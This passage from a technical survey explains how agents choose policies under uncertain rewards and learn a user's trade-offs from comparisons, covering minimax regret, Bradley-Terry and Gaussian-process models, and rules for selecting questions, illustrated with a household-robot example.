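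Engineers with quite different priors can still agree on B for this robot, because with linear utility and fixed units only the prior's mean matters, and any mean between 1/3 and 5/7 leads to B. The other two rules also depend on a judgement about the owner, which is made in choosing the set $W$. Cutting $W$ off at 0.6 was enough to change the regret rule's choice.

### When caution makes the agent useless

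Maximin can leave most of what the engineer knows unused. If each reward has its own upper and lower bound, the worst case for every policy is that all rewards are at their lower bounds, so the upper bounds have no effect on the choice. In their 2009 tests, Regan and Boutilier compared maximin with minimax regret on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, using a simulated user who answered questions about rewards. After each answer, they computed a policy under each rule and compared it with the best policy for the user's true rewards. The minimax-regret policies lost much less than the maximin policies, and they also did better on a problem of allocating computing resources to servers. Maximin's disregard of the upper bounds may explain these results. Part of the advantage may also come from better questions, since in some versions each rule influenced which questions the program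 asked.

Xu and Mannor also worry that planning for the worst case may be too conservative, so they compute all the efficient compromises between performance under the most plausible rewards and performance in the worst case. If the engineer's best guess for the robot is $w=0.8$, A scores 8.2 at that guess and 1 in the worst case, while B scores 7.6 and 6. Choosing B gives up 0.6 at the best guess to gain 5 in the worst case, and many engineers would probably accept that without settling on a general rule.

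Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, such as "a giant pot of gold". How cautious it is depends on the baseline it compares its options with. If the starting position scores zero under every sampled weight vector, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. Using typical training behaviour as the baseline worked best in Lavaland, but the test maps there closely resembled the training maps.

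Minimax regret counts missed gains, so it should make an agent less timid than maximin does, but it can also make the agent too bold. Suppose a robot can enter unfamiliar ground worth anything from −100 to 100, or go around it for a value of 0. Both options have a maximum regret of 100, and if the robot may randomise, it minimises its maximum regret by tossing a coin. That is reasonable if the ground might hide a shortcut, but absurd if it might be lava. When harm is irreversible, being too timid seems better than being too bold. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, recommend asking the user for more information when the lowest achievable maximum regret is too high.

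It may also be possible to avoid committing. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe a mining company that could breach its delivery contracts to pursue a risky but potentially lucrative excavation. The penalty for a breach is known, but the damage to the company's reputation is hard to price. They suggest learning a policy for each of many possible prices and letting the managers choose after seeing the alternatives. For the robot with uniform weights, letting owners choose among A, B and D instead of committing to B adds about 0.8 points on average.

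## Learning a utility function from comparisons

An owner who has only A, B and D to choose from can look at all three and pick one. With dozens of policies and ten objectives, comparing them all would take too long. A program can instead show the owner a few options at a time, ask which they prefer, and estimate a utility function from the answers. It can then predict how much the owner would like policies they haven't seen.

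### If the owner makes no mistakes

As noted earlier, an owner with linear utility who chooses B over D must have a weight on speed above 1/3, so the program can discard every lower weight. With more objectives, each answer splits the possible weight vectors along a flat boundary, and the program keeps the side that fits the answer. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) states that such methods assume that one true utility function exists, that the user answers without error, and that the answers are recorded correctly.

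This assumption can easily fail. If the owner's true weight is 0.3, D is worth 6.9 and B 6.6, which is close enough that the owner could misjudge them. If the owner picks B by mistake, the program rules out the true weight, and no later answer can restore it. If the owner then picks D when asked again, no weight fits both answers.

### Allowing for mistakes

Most methods therefore treat an answer as evidence, not proof. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that the owner chooses B over D as

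$$P(\text{B over D}\mid w) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[u(\text{B})-u(\text{D})]\big)}$$

The sensitivity $\beta$ sets how reliably the owner notices a difference in utility. At $\beta=0$ the owner answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer.

The program then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each weight. It multiplies the prior probability of each weight by the probability that an owner with that weight would give the observed answer, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally likely at first, the sensitivity is 1, and the owner chooses B over D.

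| Weight on speed | Utility of B minus utility of D | Probability of choosing B | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.2 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The weight of 0.2 becomes unlikely but stays possible. If the owner next chooses B over A, the probability of that weight rises to 0.18, because an owner with a low weight on speed is the most likely to reject A. The probabilities of the other two weights become 0.54 and 0.28.

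The posterior after the first answer depends heavily on the sensitivity $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the answer has little effect, and the posterior is 0.29, 0.33 and 0.37. With $\beta = 5$, the posterior is almost exactly 0, 0.5 and 0.5, as if the owner never made mistakes. An engineer who overestimates the owner's reliability will therefore become confident too soon.

The main alternative is the probit model. Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, assume that the user perceives each option's utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and picks the option that seems better. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so

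$$P(\text{B over D}\mid w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(\text{B})-u(\text{D})}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=1.2$, the posterior after the first answer is 0.12, 0.40 and 0.49, nearly the same as before. The choice between the two models is mostly a matter of mathematical convenience.

In a simpler model, the user has the same chance of answering wrongly whatever the options. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, object that people make more mistakes when two options are close in utility. This seems right, but the difficulty of a question doesn't depend only on the utility gap. If the owner compares B with a copy of B whose safety is 5.9 instead of 6, the gap at equal weights is 0.05, so the Bradley-Terry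 model with a sensitivity of 1 predicts that the owner picks the copy 49% of the time. Hardly anyone would, because the copy is slightly less safe and no faster. In the model, this question is almost as hard as the choice between A and D, which really is difficult.

These models also usually treat mistakes as independent. If the owner chooses B over D three times, the probability falls from 0.2 to below 0.01. This is reasonable if the owner reconsiders the choice each time, but an owner who just repeats a remembered answer provides no new evidence.

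### Utility functions of unknown shape

With linear utility and two objectives, the program has only one number to estimate. If utility may be non-linear, it has to estimate a whole function. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the utilities of any finite list of outcomes have a joint normal distribution. It consists of a mean function $\mu$, which gives the best guess of each outcome's utility, and a kernel $k$, which gives the covariance between the utilities of two outcomes. A common kernel is

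$$k(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{v}') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Outcomes that are close together relative to the length $\ell$ then have similar utilities, so an answer about B and D also changes the estimates for policies that resemble either one.

Ryzhov (2026), in *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning*, gives an especially clear formula for the update. If the user chooses B over D, the new mean is

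$$\mu'(\mathbf{v}) = \mu(\mathbf{v}) + \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{\phi(\eta/r)}{\Phi(\eta/r)}\,\big[k(\mathbf{v},\text{B})-k(\mathbf{v},\text{D})\big]$$

Here $\eta=\mu(\text{B})-\mu(\text{D})$ is the expected gap between the options, $r^2$ is the variance of the gap including the noise in the answer, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density. The fraction $\phi/\Phi$ measures how surprising the answer is. If the estimates already strongly favored B ($\eta/r=2$), the fraction is 0.06. If they favored D equally strongly, it is 2.4, so the estimates move about 40 times as far. A similar formula reduces the covariances, so each answer lowers the uncertainty.

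In the robot example, suppose every outcome's utility starts with mean 0 and variance 1, $\ell$ is 4, and the noise in the gap has variance 0.5. After the owner chooses B over D, B's estimated utility is 0.42 and D's is −0.42. A's estimate rises to 0.22 because A is much closer to B than to D. C is about halfway between B and D, so its estimate rises only to 0.04 and its variance hardly changes.

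The formula is an approximation. An answer shows only which option seemed better, not by how much, so the exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process. Ryzhov replaces it with the Gaussian process that has the same means and covariances, and uses that as the prior for the next answer. Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced the probit model for Gaussian processes in 2005, and most of the work in the line they started approximates the posterior for all the answers together. This avoids building one approximation on another, but the program has to redo the calculation as answers come in. Zintgraf and colleagues take this approach, and *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) still uses Chu and Ghahramani's model to learn a user's utility over several objectives.

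Ryzhov proves that the errors in his method don't prevent the program from finding the best option, provided that it sometimes replaces a proposed pair with two options that are closer together. In one of his examples, the guaranteed loss after $n$ comparisons shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$. If the user could give numerical scores with normally distributed noise, the rate would be $n^{-3/8}$. Halving the guaranteed loss therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons, but only about six times as many scores. Comparisons may still be worth using, since they are easier for the user to make and people's scores are often much less reliable than the theory assumes.

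### Building in that more is better

A plain Gaussian process doesn't include the assumption that more of each objective is better. In the robot example, an imaginary policy with a speed of 10 and a safety of 8 would be better than B on both objectives. Yet after the single answer, its estimated utility is only 0.36, against 0.42 for B, because it is some distance from B.

Zintgraf and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to start from a mean function that is a weighted sum with equal weights, so that better outcomes have higher expected utility before the user has compared anything. The other is to add virtual comparisons without asking the user. Whenever the program shows the user a new option, it also records that the option is worse than the ideal point, which has the best value of every objective, and better than the nadir point, which has the worst. For the robot, the ideal point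 is (10, 9) and the nadir point is (2, 1).

They tested both remedies on simulated users with five objectives, averaging results over all question types and 100 runs of each. Either remedy improved on a model with neither. But keeping the linear mean throughout eventually gave worse results than never using it, because it is only a guess about the user. The best combination used the linear mean for the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

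Virtual comparisons enforce the assumption only loosely. B and E both beat (2, 1) and lose to (10, 9), so these comparisons don't imply that B is better than E. The program could add "B over E" too, but a large problem has far too many such pairs to add them all.

Wang and colleagues instead use neural networks whose weights are all positive, which guarantees that raising an objective never lowers the estimated utility. They train eight of these networks from different starting points and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. On six simulated problems, with 20 repetitions each, this ensemble found better solutions than a Gaussian process. A linear model did slightly better than the ensemble when the true utility function was linear, but worse otherwise.

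Removing the positive-weight constraint made the ensemble worse, which suggests that the assumption is useful. However, the unconstrained ensemble still beat the Gaussian process, so the constraint can't explain the whole advantage. Wang and colleagues also report that the Gaussian process gave poor estimates of its uncertainty, mainly because comparisons don't determine the scale of a utility function. It still predicted well which option the user would prefer.

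It may also be possible to keep the Gaussian process and add the constraint. The method in *Conditioning Gaussian Processes on Almost Anything* (Moss, Astfalck and colleagues, 2026) steers sampling from a Gaussian process towards functions that satisfy a chosen condition. In one example, it takes milliseconds to fit curves that must always rise and stay within bounds. The method should also work with comparisons, because it needs only a formula for the probability of an answer under a given function. Zintgraf and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both tested the value of the "more is better" assumption on simulated users whose utility increased in every objective. Real users may violate the assumption if they care about something the engineer didn't list.

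### Pairs, rankings and clusters

A program can ask for more than one comparison at a time. Zintgraf and colleagues studied four kinds of question, each of which adds one new option per round:

- **Pairwise:** the user compares the new option with the winner of the previous round.
- **Ranking:** the user inserts the new option into a ranked list of all the options so far.
- **Clustering:** the user picks the best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.
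- **Top-rank:** the user ranks the best few options and leaves the rest in one group.

The program turns every response into pairwise comparisons. Suppose the robot's owner gives speed a weight of 0.6, makes no mistakes and sees the five policies in alphabetical order. The owner's full ranking is B, A, C, D, E.

| Question type | Comparisons the program records | Weights still possible |
|---|---|---|
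| Pairwise | B over each of the others | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| Clustering, with A and C good, D and E bad | B over A and C; A and C over D and E | 0.50 to 0.71 |
| Top-rank, with two places | B over A; A over C, D and E | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Ranking | B over A, A over C, C over D, D over E | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Pairwise questions and ranking both produce four comparisons here, but ranking narrows the weights to a third of the range. Every pairwise question includes the current winner, so the program gets no information about how the losers compare with each other. But B is the best policy throughout all four ranges, and the extra precision is useful only if it changes the choice or helps the program find better options to show.

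Zintgraf and colleagues gave each simulated user a randomly generated utility function, a weighted sum of non-linear increasing functions of the objectives. Over 100 runs with five objectives, pairwise questions did worse than ranking, clustering and top-rank questions, especially when the answers were noisy. Ranking generally did best, though its lead over clustering and top-rank wasn't significant when there was a lot of noise. The other three types saved time and also ended at a higher utility than pairwise questions.

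The set-up may favour ranking, however. It measures progress by the number of rounds, and placing a tenth option in a list takes more work than comparing two options. The simulated users also judged every option afresh in each round, and the program kept their old answers, so repeated rankings could average out mistakes. A real user would probably leave most of the previous list unchanged.

Zintgraf and colleagues then recruited 50 crowd workers to choose between job offers, which differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each worker chose for an imaginary person, whose preferences were described in plain words. The researchers based the description on a utility function they had written down, so they could calculate how good the chosen jobs were. Everyone spent one minute on each of three question types (the study left out top-rank).

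In that minute, the workers answered about 15 pairwise questions but only eight to ten ranking or clustering questions. All three types led to similar utility, so the advantage ranking had in simulation didn't appear. This may be because the job problem had three objectives instead of five, because the workers had little time, or because they made different mistakes from the simulated users. The study gives no evidence that ranking leads real people to better choices.

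It does show that people liked ranking. The workers most often chose it as the best tool for making decisions, although they were slightly more likely to call it too much effort. They felt best understood by the program when answering pairwise questions. Clustering was the least popular, which surprised Zintgraf and colleagues because they had expected it to be the easiest.

The last test involved a real decision about traffic lights in Amsterdam, where the city uses simulation software to compare ways of controlling them. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour in one of the city's busiest areas under 256 settings. The 11 objectives measured delays and queue lengths for different directions and kinds of traffic. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two experts from the city used the tool until they were satisfied with a setting.

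| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type used first | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22, in 4:06 minutes | 20, in 2:37 minutes |
| Ranking questions | 8, in 1:43 minutes | 12, in 6:14 minutes |
| Preferred type | Ranking | Ranking |

Both experts needed about half as many ranking questions as pairwise ones. But each spent longer on whichever type came first, so the times don't show that either type is faster. The two experts chose the same setting when ranking and different settings when answering pairwise questions, so for at least one of them the setting depended on the type of question. Nobody knows which setting was better for the city, because the experts' true utility functions are unknown. The trial, which had two participants, shows that busy professionals can get through a problem with 11 objectives in a few minutes, but not that they reach the right answer.

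### When the user cannot compare

All the methods so far require the user to pick the better option, but the owner who considers both 0.3 and 0.5 reasonable weights on speed can't rank B and D. Drago and colleagues let users answer that the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared.

The usual practice is to discard answers that two options can't be compared, as in the 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues for learning rewards from human comparisons. When the goal is to learn a trade-off, this discards the wrong data. If the owner says that B is better than E and that B and D can't be compared, only the first answer is kept. But B scores higher than E at every weight, so that answer gives no information about the trade-off. Recording the discarded answer as a tie would be no better, because the program would then estimate that $w$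 is close to 1/3, the only weight at which B and D are equal.

To use the fourth answer, Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the list of differences in utility between the two options, one for each of $n$ objectives. Each answer gets a score:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i \qquad h_{\text{equal}} = a \qquad h_{\text{cannot}} = \lambda\sqrt{n}\;\text{std}(\boldsymbol{\delta}) + b$$

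The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the four exponentials. The constants $a$ and $b$ reflect how readily the user gives either of the last two answers, and $\lambda$ is the user's sensitivity to conflict. The standard deviation of the differences is large when one option is much faster but much less safe than the other.

Suppose the utility of each objective is just its score, with $a=1$, $b=0$ and $\lambda=0.5$.

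| Pair | First is better | Second is better | Equally good | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| B and E | 0.68 | under 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

B and D conflict, so the user will probably decline to choose. B dominates E, so the user will probably prefer B. The remaining 16% comes from a weakness in the model: B's advantage is larger on speed than on safety, which raises the standard deviation and is therefore treated as disagreement, even though both differences favour B. With two or three objectives, a suitable $\lambda$ ensures that a preference for the dominant option is always more likely than "cannot compare". With four or more, no value of $\lambda$ can both ensure this and make "cannot compare" the most likely answer in every case of extreme conflict.

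With a single objective there can be no conflict. If the model then leaves out the fourth answer, it reduces to an older extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. Without ties as well, it is Bradley-Terry itself.

### Why four answers are harder to learn from

To fit such a model, a program minimises a loss, here the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the user's answers. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the difference in utility. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck above the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model can have a loss that is convex in $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ for all four answers and also meet some modest requirements:

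- If one option is far better on every objective, a preference for it is the likeliest answer.
- If the options are equal on every objective, "equally good" is the likeliest.
- If each option is far better on some objective, "cannot compare" is the likeliest.

The proof uses pairs in which the first option is better by $x$ on speed and worse by $x$ on safety, with $x$ ranging from very negative to very positive. At both extremes, "cannot compare" must be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability stays above 1/4 and its loss approaches a finite limit. A convex function with finite limits at both ends must be constant, so "cannot compare" has the same probability $p$ for every $x$. At $x=0$, "equally good" must be more likely than "cannot compare", so $p$ is below 1/2.

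At the extremes, the probability of "equally good" must be below $p$. If it approached a positive limit at either end, the convex loss would prevent it from falling toward that end, so it would end up above $p$. It must therefore fall to zero at both ends. The two preferences then share the remaining $1-p$, which is more than 1/2. Since each must stay below $p$, neither can fall to zero, and by the earlier argument both are constant too. The probability of "equally good" is then also constant, so it must be zero everywhere. But "equally good" has to be the most likely answer at $x=0$, so no such model exists.

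In practice, a program may therefore return a model that isn't the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error, but the bound includes a term that grows with the share of "cannot compare" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a limited number of convex problems. For three or more, they leave finding an efficient procedure as an open question.

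### What the answers can and cannot identify

Even unlimited data and a perfect fit would leave some questions open. Zintgraf and colleagues know each option's score on every objective and have to learn only how the user combines them. Drago and colleagues know only how many objectives there are, and try to learn the objectives themselves. They prove that, if the user follows their model and the pairs are varied enough, the answers determine the sum of the objectives, which decides the direction of a clear preference. How much more the answers determine depends on the number of objectives:

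| Objectives | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing further |
| 2 | Which objective is which, and the scale of the conflict between them |
| 3 or more | The scale of the conflict, and which of infinitely many rotated versions of the objectives is the true one |

The scale is unknown because strong conflict with a low sensitivity $\lambda$ produces the same answers as mild conflict with a high $\lambda$. The program has to assume a value for $\lambda$, and if that value is too high, the learned objectives will seem to conflict less than they do. Suppose the true $\lambda$ for the robot's owner is 30% of the assumed one. Varying the weight on the learned objectives from 0 to 1 then corresponds to varying the true weight only from 0.35 to 0.65. B is best throughout that range, so the program would never offer A or D. B is still optimal for some weights, but owners with the strongest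 views would not be offered the option that suits them best.

With three objectives, the guarantee is weaker. Policies learned for roughly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, but policies for more extreme weights may be only approximately Pareto-optimal.

Drago and colleagues illustrate this in a grid of 25 cells, using 5,000 comparisons per run from a simulated expert. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and staying near the top row, the program recovered both almost exactly, apart from constant shifts. When they added a third objective, avoiding cells next to obstacles, the program attributed part of the obstacle penalty to the other two. The simulated expert followed the model exactly and the program was given the true $\lambda$, so a real user would probably be harder to learn from.

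No people took part, so it is unclear whether users would give the four answers as intended. Drago and colleagues cite some encouraging behavioural studies. Tversky and Shafir (1992) found that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) found that people allowed to defer chose more consistently than people forced to choose. But Dhar (1997) found that people also defer more when options are similarly attractive, so some users may say "cannot compare" when they mean "equally good".

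When the objectives are already known, as they are for the robot, the fourth answer has a simpler use. If the owner sincerely says that B and D can't be compared, the weights the owner finds reasonable lie on both sides of 1/3. If the owner also prefers B to A, those weights all lie below 5/7. The program can then drop A and keep both B and D, without assuming that the owner has a single weight.

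## Choosing which question to ask and when to stop

The traffic experts in Amsterdam had 75 settings to choose from, which make 2,775 possible pairs. That is too many for anyone to compare, so a program needs one rule for choosing questions and another for deciding when to stop. The rules differ mainly in whether an answer counts as useful whenever it narrows down the user's weights or only when it could lead to a better policy.

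### Four ways to score a question

Suppose the robot's owner has linear utility, never makes mistakes and gives speed a weight $w$ that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without asking anything, the program would choose B, which is worth 7 on average.

Information gain measures how much an answer reduces the program's uncertainty about the weight, on average:

$$I(w; r\mid q) = H(r\mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(r\mid q, w)\big]$$

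Here $r$ is the answer to question $q$, and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, 0 for a certain outcome). The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the owner will say. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the owner's weight. This remaining uncertainty is zero if the owner never makes mistakes. The question "A or D?" splits the weights at 0.5, so both answers are equally likely and the gain is 1 bit. "B or D?" splits them at 1/3, so the gain is about 0.92 bits.

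The expected value of information measures how much the answer improves the choice of policy:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_{r} P(r\mid q)\,\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi)\mid r\big] - \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi)\big]$$

If the owner answers "A" to "A or D?", the average weight rises to 0.75 and A becomes the best choice, worth 7.75. If the owner answers "D", the average weight falls to 0.25 and D is best, worth 7.25. The mean of the two is 7.5, so the question is worth 0.5 points. For "B or D?", the program gets 7.33 from B with probability 2/3 and 7.83 from D with probability 1/3, which also averages 7.5.

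Expected improvement comes from Bayesian optimisation, where a program searches for an option that beats the best one so far. If $\pi^+$ is the current favourite, a new option $\pi$ scores

$$\text{EI}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; u(\pi)-u(\pi^+)\big)\big]$$

This rule suits pairwise questions in which the user compares each new option with the previous winner. With B as the favourite, D scores 0.5, A scores 0.29 and C scores 0.125. The scores for D and A equal the value of information of comparing each with B. But "B or C?" has a value of information of 0.47, nearly four times C's expected improvement. Expected improvement is lower because, unlike value of information, it doesn't account for the fact that an owner who prefers C to B has a weight below 1/4 and would like D even more.

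The remaining rule looks for the largest reduction of maximum regret. Let $\text{MMR}(W)$ be the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves when the weight lies in $W$, and let $W_r$ be the part of $W$ that fits answer $r$. The score of a question is

$$\text{MMR}(W) - \max_{r}\,\text{MMR}(W_r)$$

so the program assumes that it will get the less helpful answer. Before any question, B has the smallest maximum regret, 3. The table compares three opening questions, assuming that the robot doesn't mix policies.

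| First question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Maximum regret after the worse answer | Average questions needed to be sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or D? | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B or D? | 0.92 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 |
| A or B? | 0.86 | 0.29 | 2 | 1.71 |

"A or D?" scores best on information and regret and ties on value, but it always requires a second question, because the owner may like B best whichever answer they give. If the program asks "B or D?" first, a third of owners answer "D" and the program can stop. The others need one more question, "A or B?", so the average is $1 + 2/3$ questions. None of the four scores reflects this advantage, because each is calculated only one question ahead.

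Information gain can also stay high after the program has enough answers to choose. If the owner has said they prefer B to both D and A, B must be the best option. Asking "A or D?" would still yield another 0.99 bits, because it would split the remaining weights, from 1/3 to 5/7, almost evenly, but the answer couldn't change the choice.

### Learning just enough to decide

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built a program based on value of information. They applied it to prenatal testing, where a pregnant woman decides whether to have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities and, after seeing the result, whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. A common guideline at the time recommended testing for all women over 35, regardless of how they felt about the risks.

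The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women. Each question is a standard gamble in which the woman chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The program compares questions with many different outcomes and values of $p$, and asks the one with the highest value of information. It then updates the distribution based on her answer.

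There are infinitely many possible values of $p$, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program needs to check only those at which two of the competing strategies are equally good. Their proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. In the robot example, if the program could choose any threshold and ask the owner whether $w$ is above it, the most valuable thresholds would be 1/3, where B and D tie, and 1/2, where A and D tie.

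They tested the program on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 women, using four fifths of the women to estimate the distribution and the rest to supply the answers. The model had 108 outcomes. It stopped when the expected loss from its recommendation fell below a threshold, and the results depended on the threshold and the mother's age:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
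|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3 to 3.9 | 5.9 to 9.0 |
| Average loss (utility runs from 0 to 1) | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.001 to 0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

A few questions were therefore enough for most women, even with 108 outcomes. But a loss of 0.28 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and someone with unusual preferences can have a large loss even when the average over the population is small. The predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask more questions than necessary. Since the answers came from recorded utilities, the test didn't measure how often women would have misjudged a gamble.

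### Spending questions where they reduce regret

A program that must give a guarantee for every possible user can instead choose questions by how much they reduce maximum regret. Calculating the exact reduction for each question takes a lot of computation, so Regan and Boutilier used two simpler rules in the 2009 tests described earlier. Their program starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for every action in every state. It then asks whether a particular reward is at least as high as the midpoint between its bounds, and either answer halves the gap.

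One rule, "halve largest gap", asks about the reward with the widest gap. The other, "current solution", also considers whether the reward matters. It picks the state $s$ and action $a$ with the highest

$$\max\{f(s,a),\; g(s,a)\}\cdot\Delta(s,a)$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap, $f$ is how often the current minimax-regret policy takes that action in that state (with later visits discounted), and $g$ is the same frequency for the policy that causes the most regret. If neither policy takes an action, learning its reward can't reduce the current regret.

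On the 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the current-solution rule reduced maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The program asked nothing about most rewards and up to eight questions about a few important ones. The gaps still had 67.8% of their original total length, compared with 15.6% under the largest-gap rule, which reduced regret more slowly.

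The pattern was similar on the server problem, which had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. These results are strong evidence that a program can find a good policy without learning the whole reward function, but weaker evidence that the method would work with people, because the simulated user always answered correctly. Few people could say whether one action in one state deserves a reward of at least 0.6, although Regan and Boutilier point out that a standard gamble can replace the number.

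### Questions that people can answer

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, avoided numbers by showing users two possible behaviours of a car and asking which was better. Their program constructs new behaviours for each question, within the limits of what the car can physically do, instead of picking from a fixed list. It selects the pair that removes the most volume. During the Bayesian update, before the program rescales the probabilities, their total falls below 1, and the drop is the volume removed. The expected drop is

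$$1 - \sum_{r} P(r\mid q)^2$$

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' method approached the right reward function faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't construct new behaviours. They also proved a bound on the number of questions and tried the method on people.

However, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, show that the formula has a serious flaw, because it can give the highest score to a question whose answer reveals nothing about the owner's weight. If the program asks the robot's owner to choose between B and an exact copy of B, either answer has a probability of 1/2 whatever the owner's weight, so the expected drop is 0.5, the highest possible for two options. The useful question "B or D?" scores only 0.44 for an owner who never makes mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal works in practice only because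 the optimisation is hard, so programs settle on a question that doesn't have the highest score.

Even when the two options differ, the difference may be too small to notice. If a household robot could move at any speed up to 10 metres per second, volume removal might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A reliable answer would halve the range of speeds the user might prefer, but most people couldn't give one.

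Information gain avoids this because its second term subtracts the user's own uncertainty. Comparing B with a nearly identical policy gives almost no information, since the owner would be guessing. The term also matters for reasonable questions. If the owner's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sensitivity of 1, "A or D?" yields 0.70 bits and "B or D?" only 0.44, because B and D have similar utilities for more owners.

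Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules in four simulated environments with 100 random reward functions, and learning was faster with information gain in all four environments. They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulations, a driving task and a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

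Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In both simulations, they were also less likely to say they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour that information gain produced. The researchers didn't compare final behaviours on the real robot.

This is good evidence against volume removal, but it doesn't show that information gain produces especially easy questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Bıyık and colleagues also had the participants rank the features first, to make their answers more consistent. Other users may be less sure of what they want.

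Choosing questions by their value of information can also produce easy ones. In the prenatal study, the probability used in the first question was on average 0.41 away from the one at which the woman would have been indifferent. The distance fell to 0.21 for the second question and 0.13 for the third, so the questions got harder as the program learned more.

A program can also ask for more than a choice between two options. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combines comparisons with questions about individual features of the behaviour. In a laboratory study of driving style, using both produced a reward significantly closer to what users wanted than comparisons alone did. Whether the feature questions are worth asking depends on how long they take, since a user could spend the same time on more comparisons.

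### Recovering the weights with few comparisons

The rules so far are for choosing a good next question, but most give no guarantee on how many questions the program will need. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm with such a guarantee. The algorithm estimates the weights and then computes the best policy for them, so the number of questions depends on the number of objectives $k$, not the number of policies.

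The algorithm starts by building a small set of basis policies. It computes the best policy for each single objective and asks the user to compare these until it finds the favourite, which becomes the benchmark. It then adds policies whose value vectors point in new directions, until every attainable value vector is a combination of the basis vectors. For the robot, A and D are enough to form the basis. Suppose the owner's true weight on speed is 0.6. Then A is worth 6.4 and D 4.8, so the owner prefers A, which becomes the benchmark.

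Next, the program has to find out how much D is worth relative to A. A direct comparison shows only that D is worth less. The program therefore dilutes A by mixing it with a policy that does nothing and is worth 0, and asks the owner to compare the mixture with D:

- Using A half the time is worth 3.2, so the owner prefers D.
- Using A three quarters of the time is worth 4.8, so the owner can't tell the difference.

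This is a binary search, and it shows that D is worth 0.75 of A. (If the benchmark were worth less than the other policy, the program would dilute the other one.) The program can now write an equation for the weight:

$$9-7w = 0.75\,(1+9w)$$

Its solution is $w=0.6$, and the best policy for that weight is B, which the owner has never seen. With more objectives, each additional basis policy needs its own binary search and adds one linear equation.

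Shao and colleagues assume that the user notices any difference in utility larger than $\epsilon$ and otherwise answers that the options are indistinguishable. Under this assumption, the algorithm needs $O(k\log(k/\epsilon))$ comparisons. The utility lost by using the resulting policy is at most

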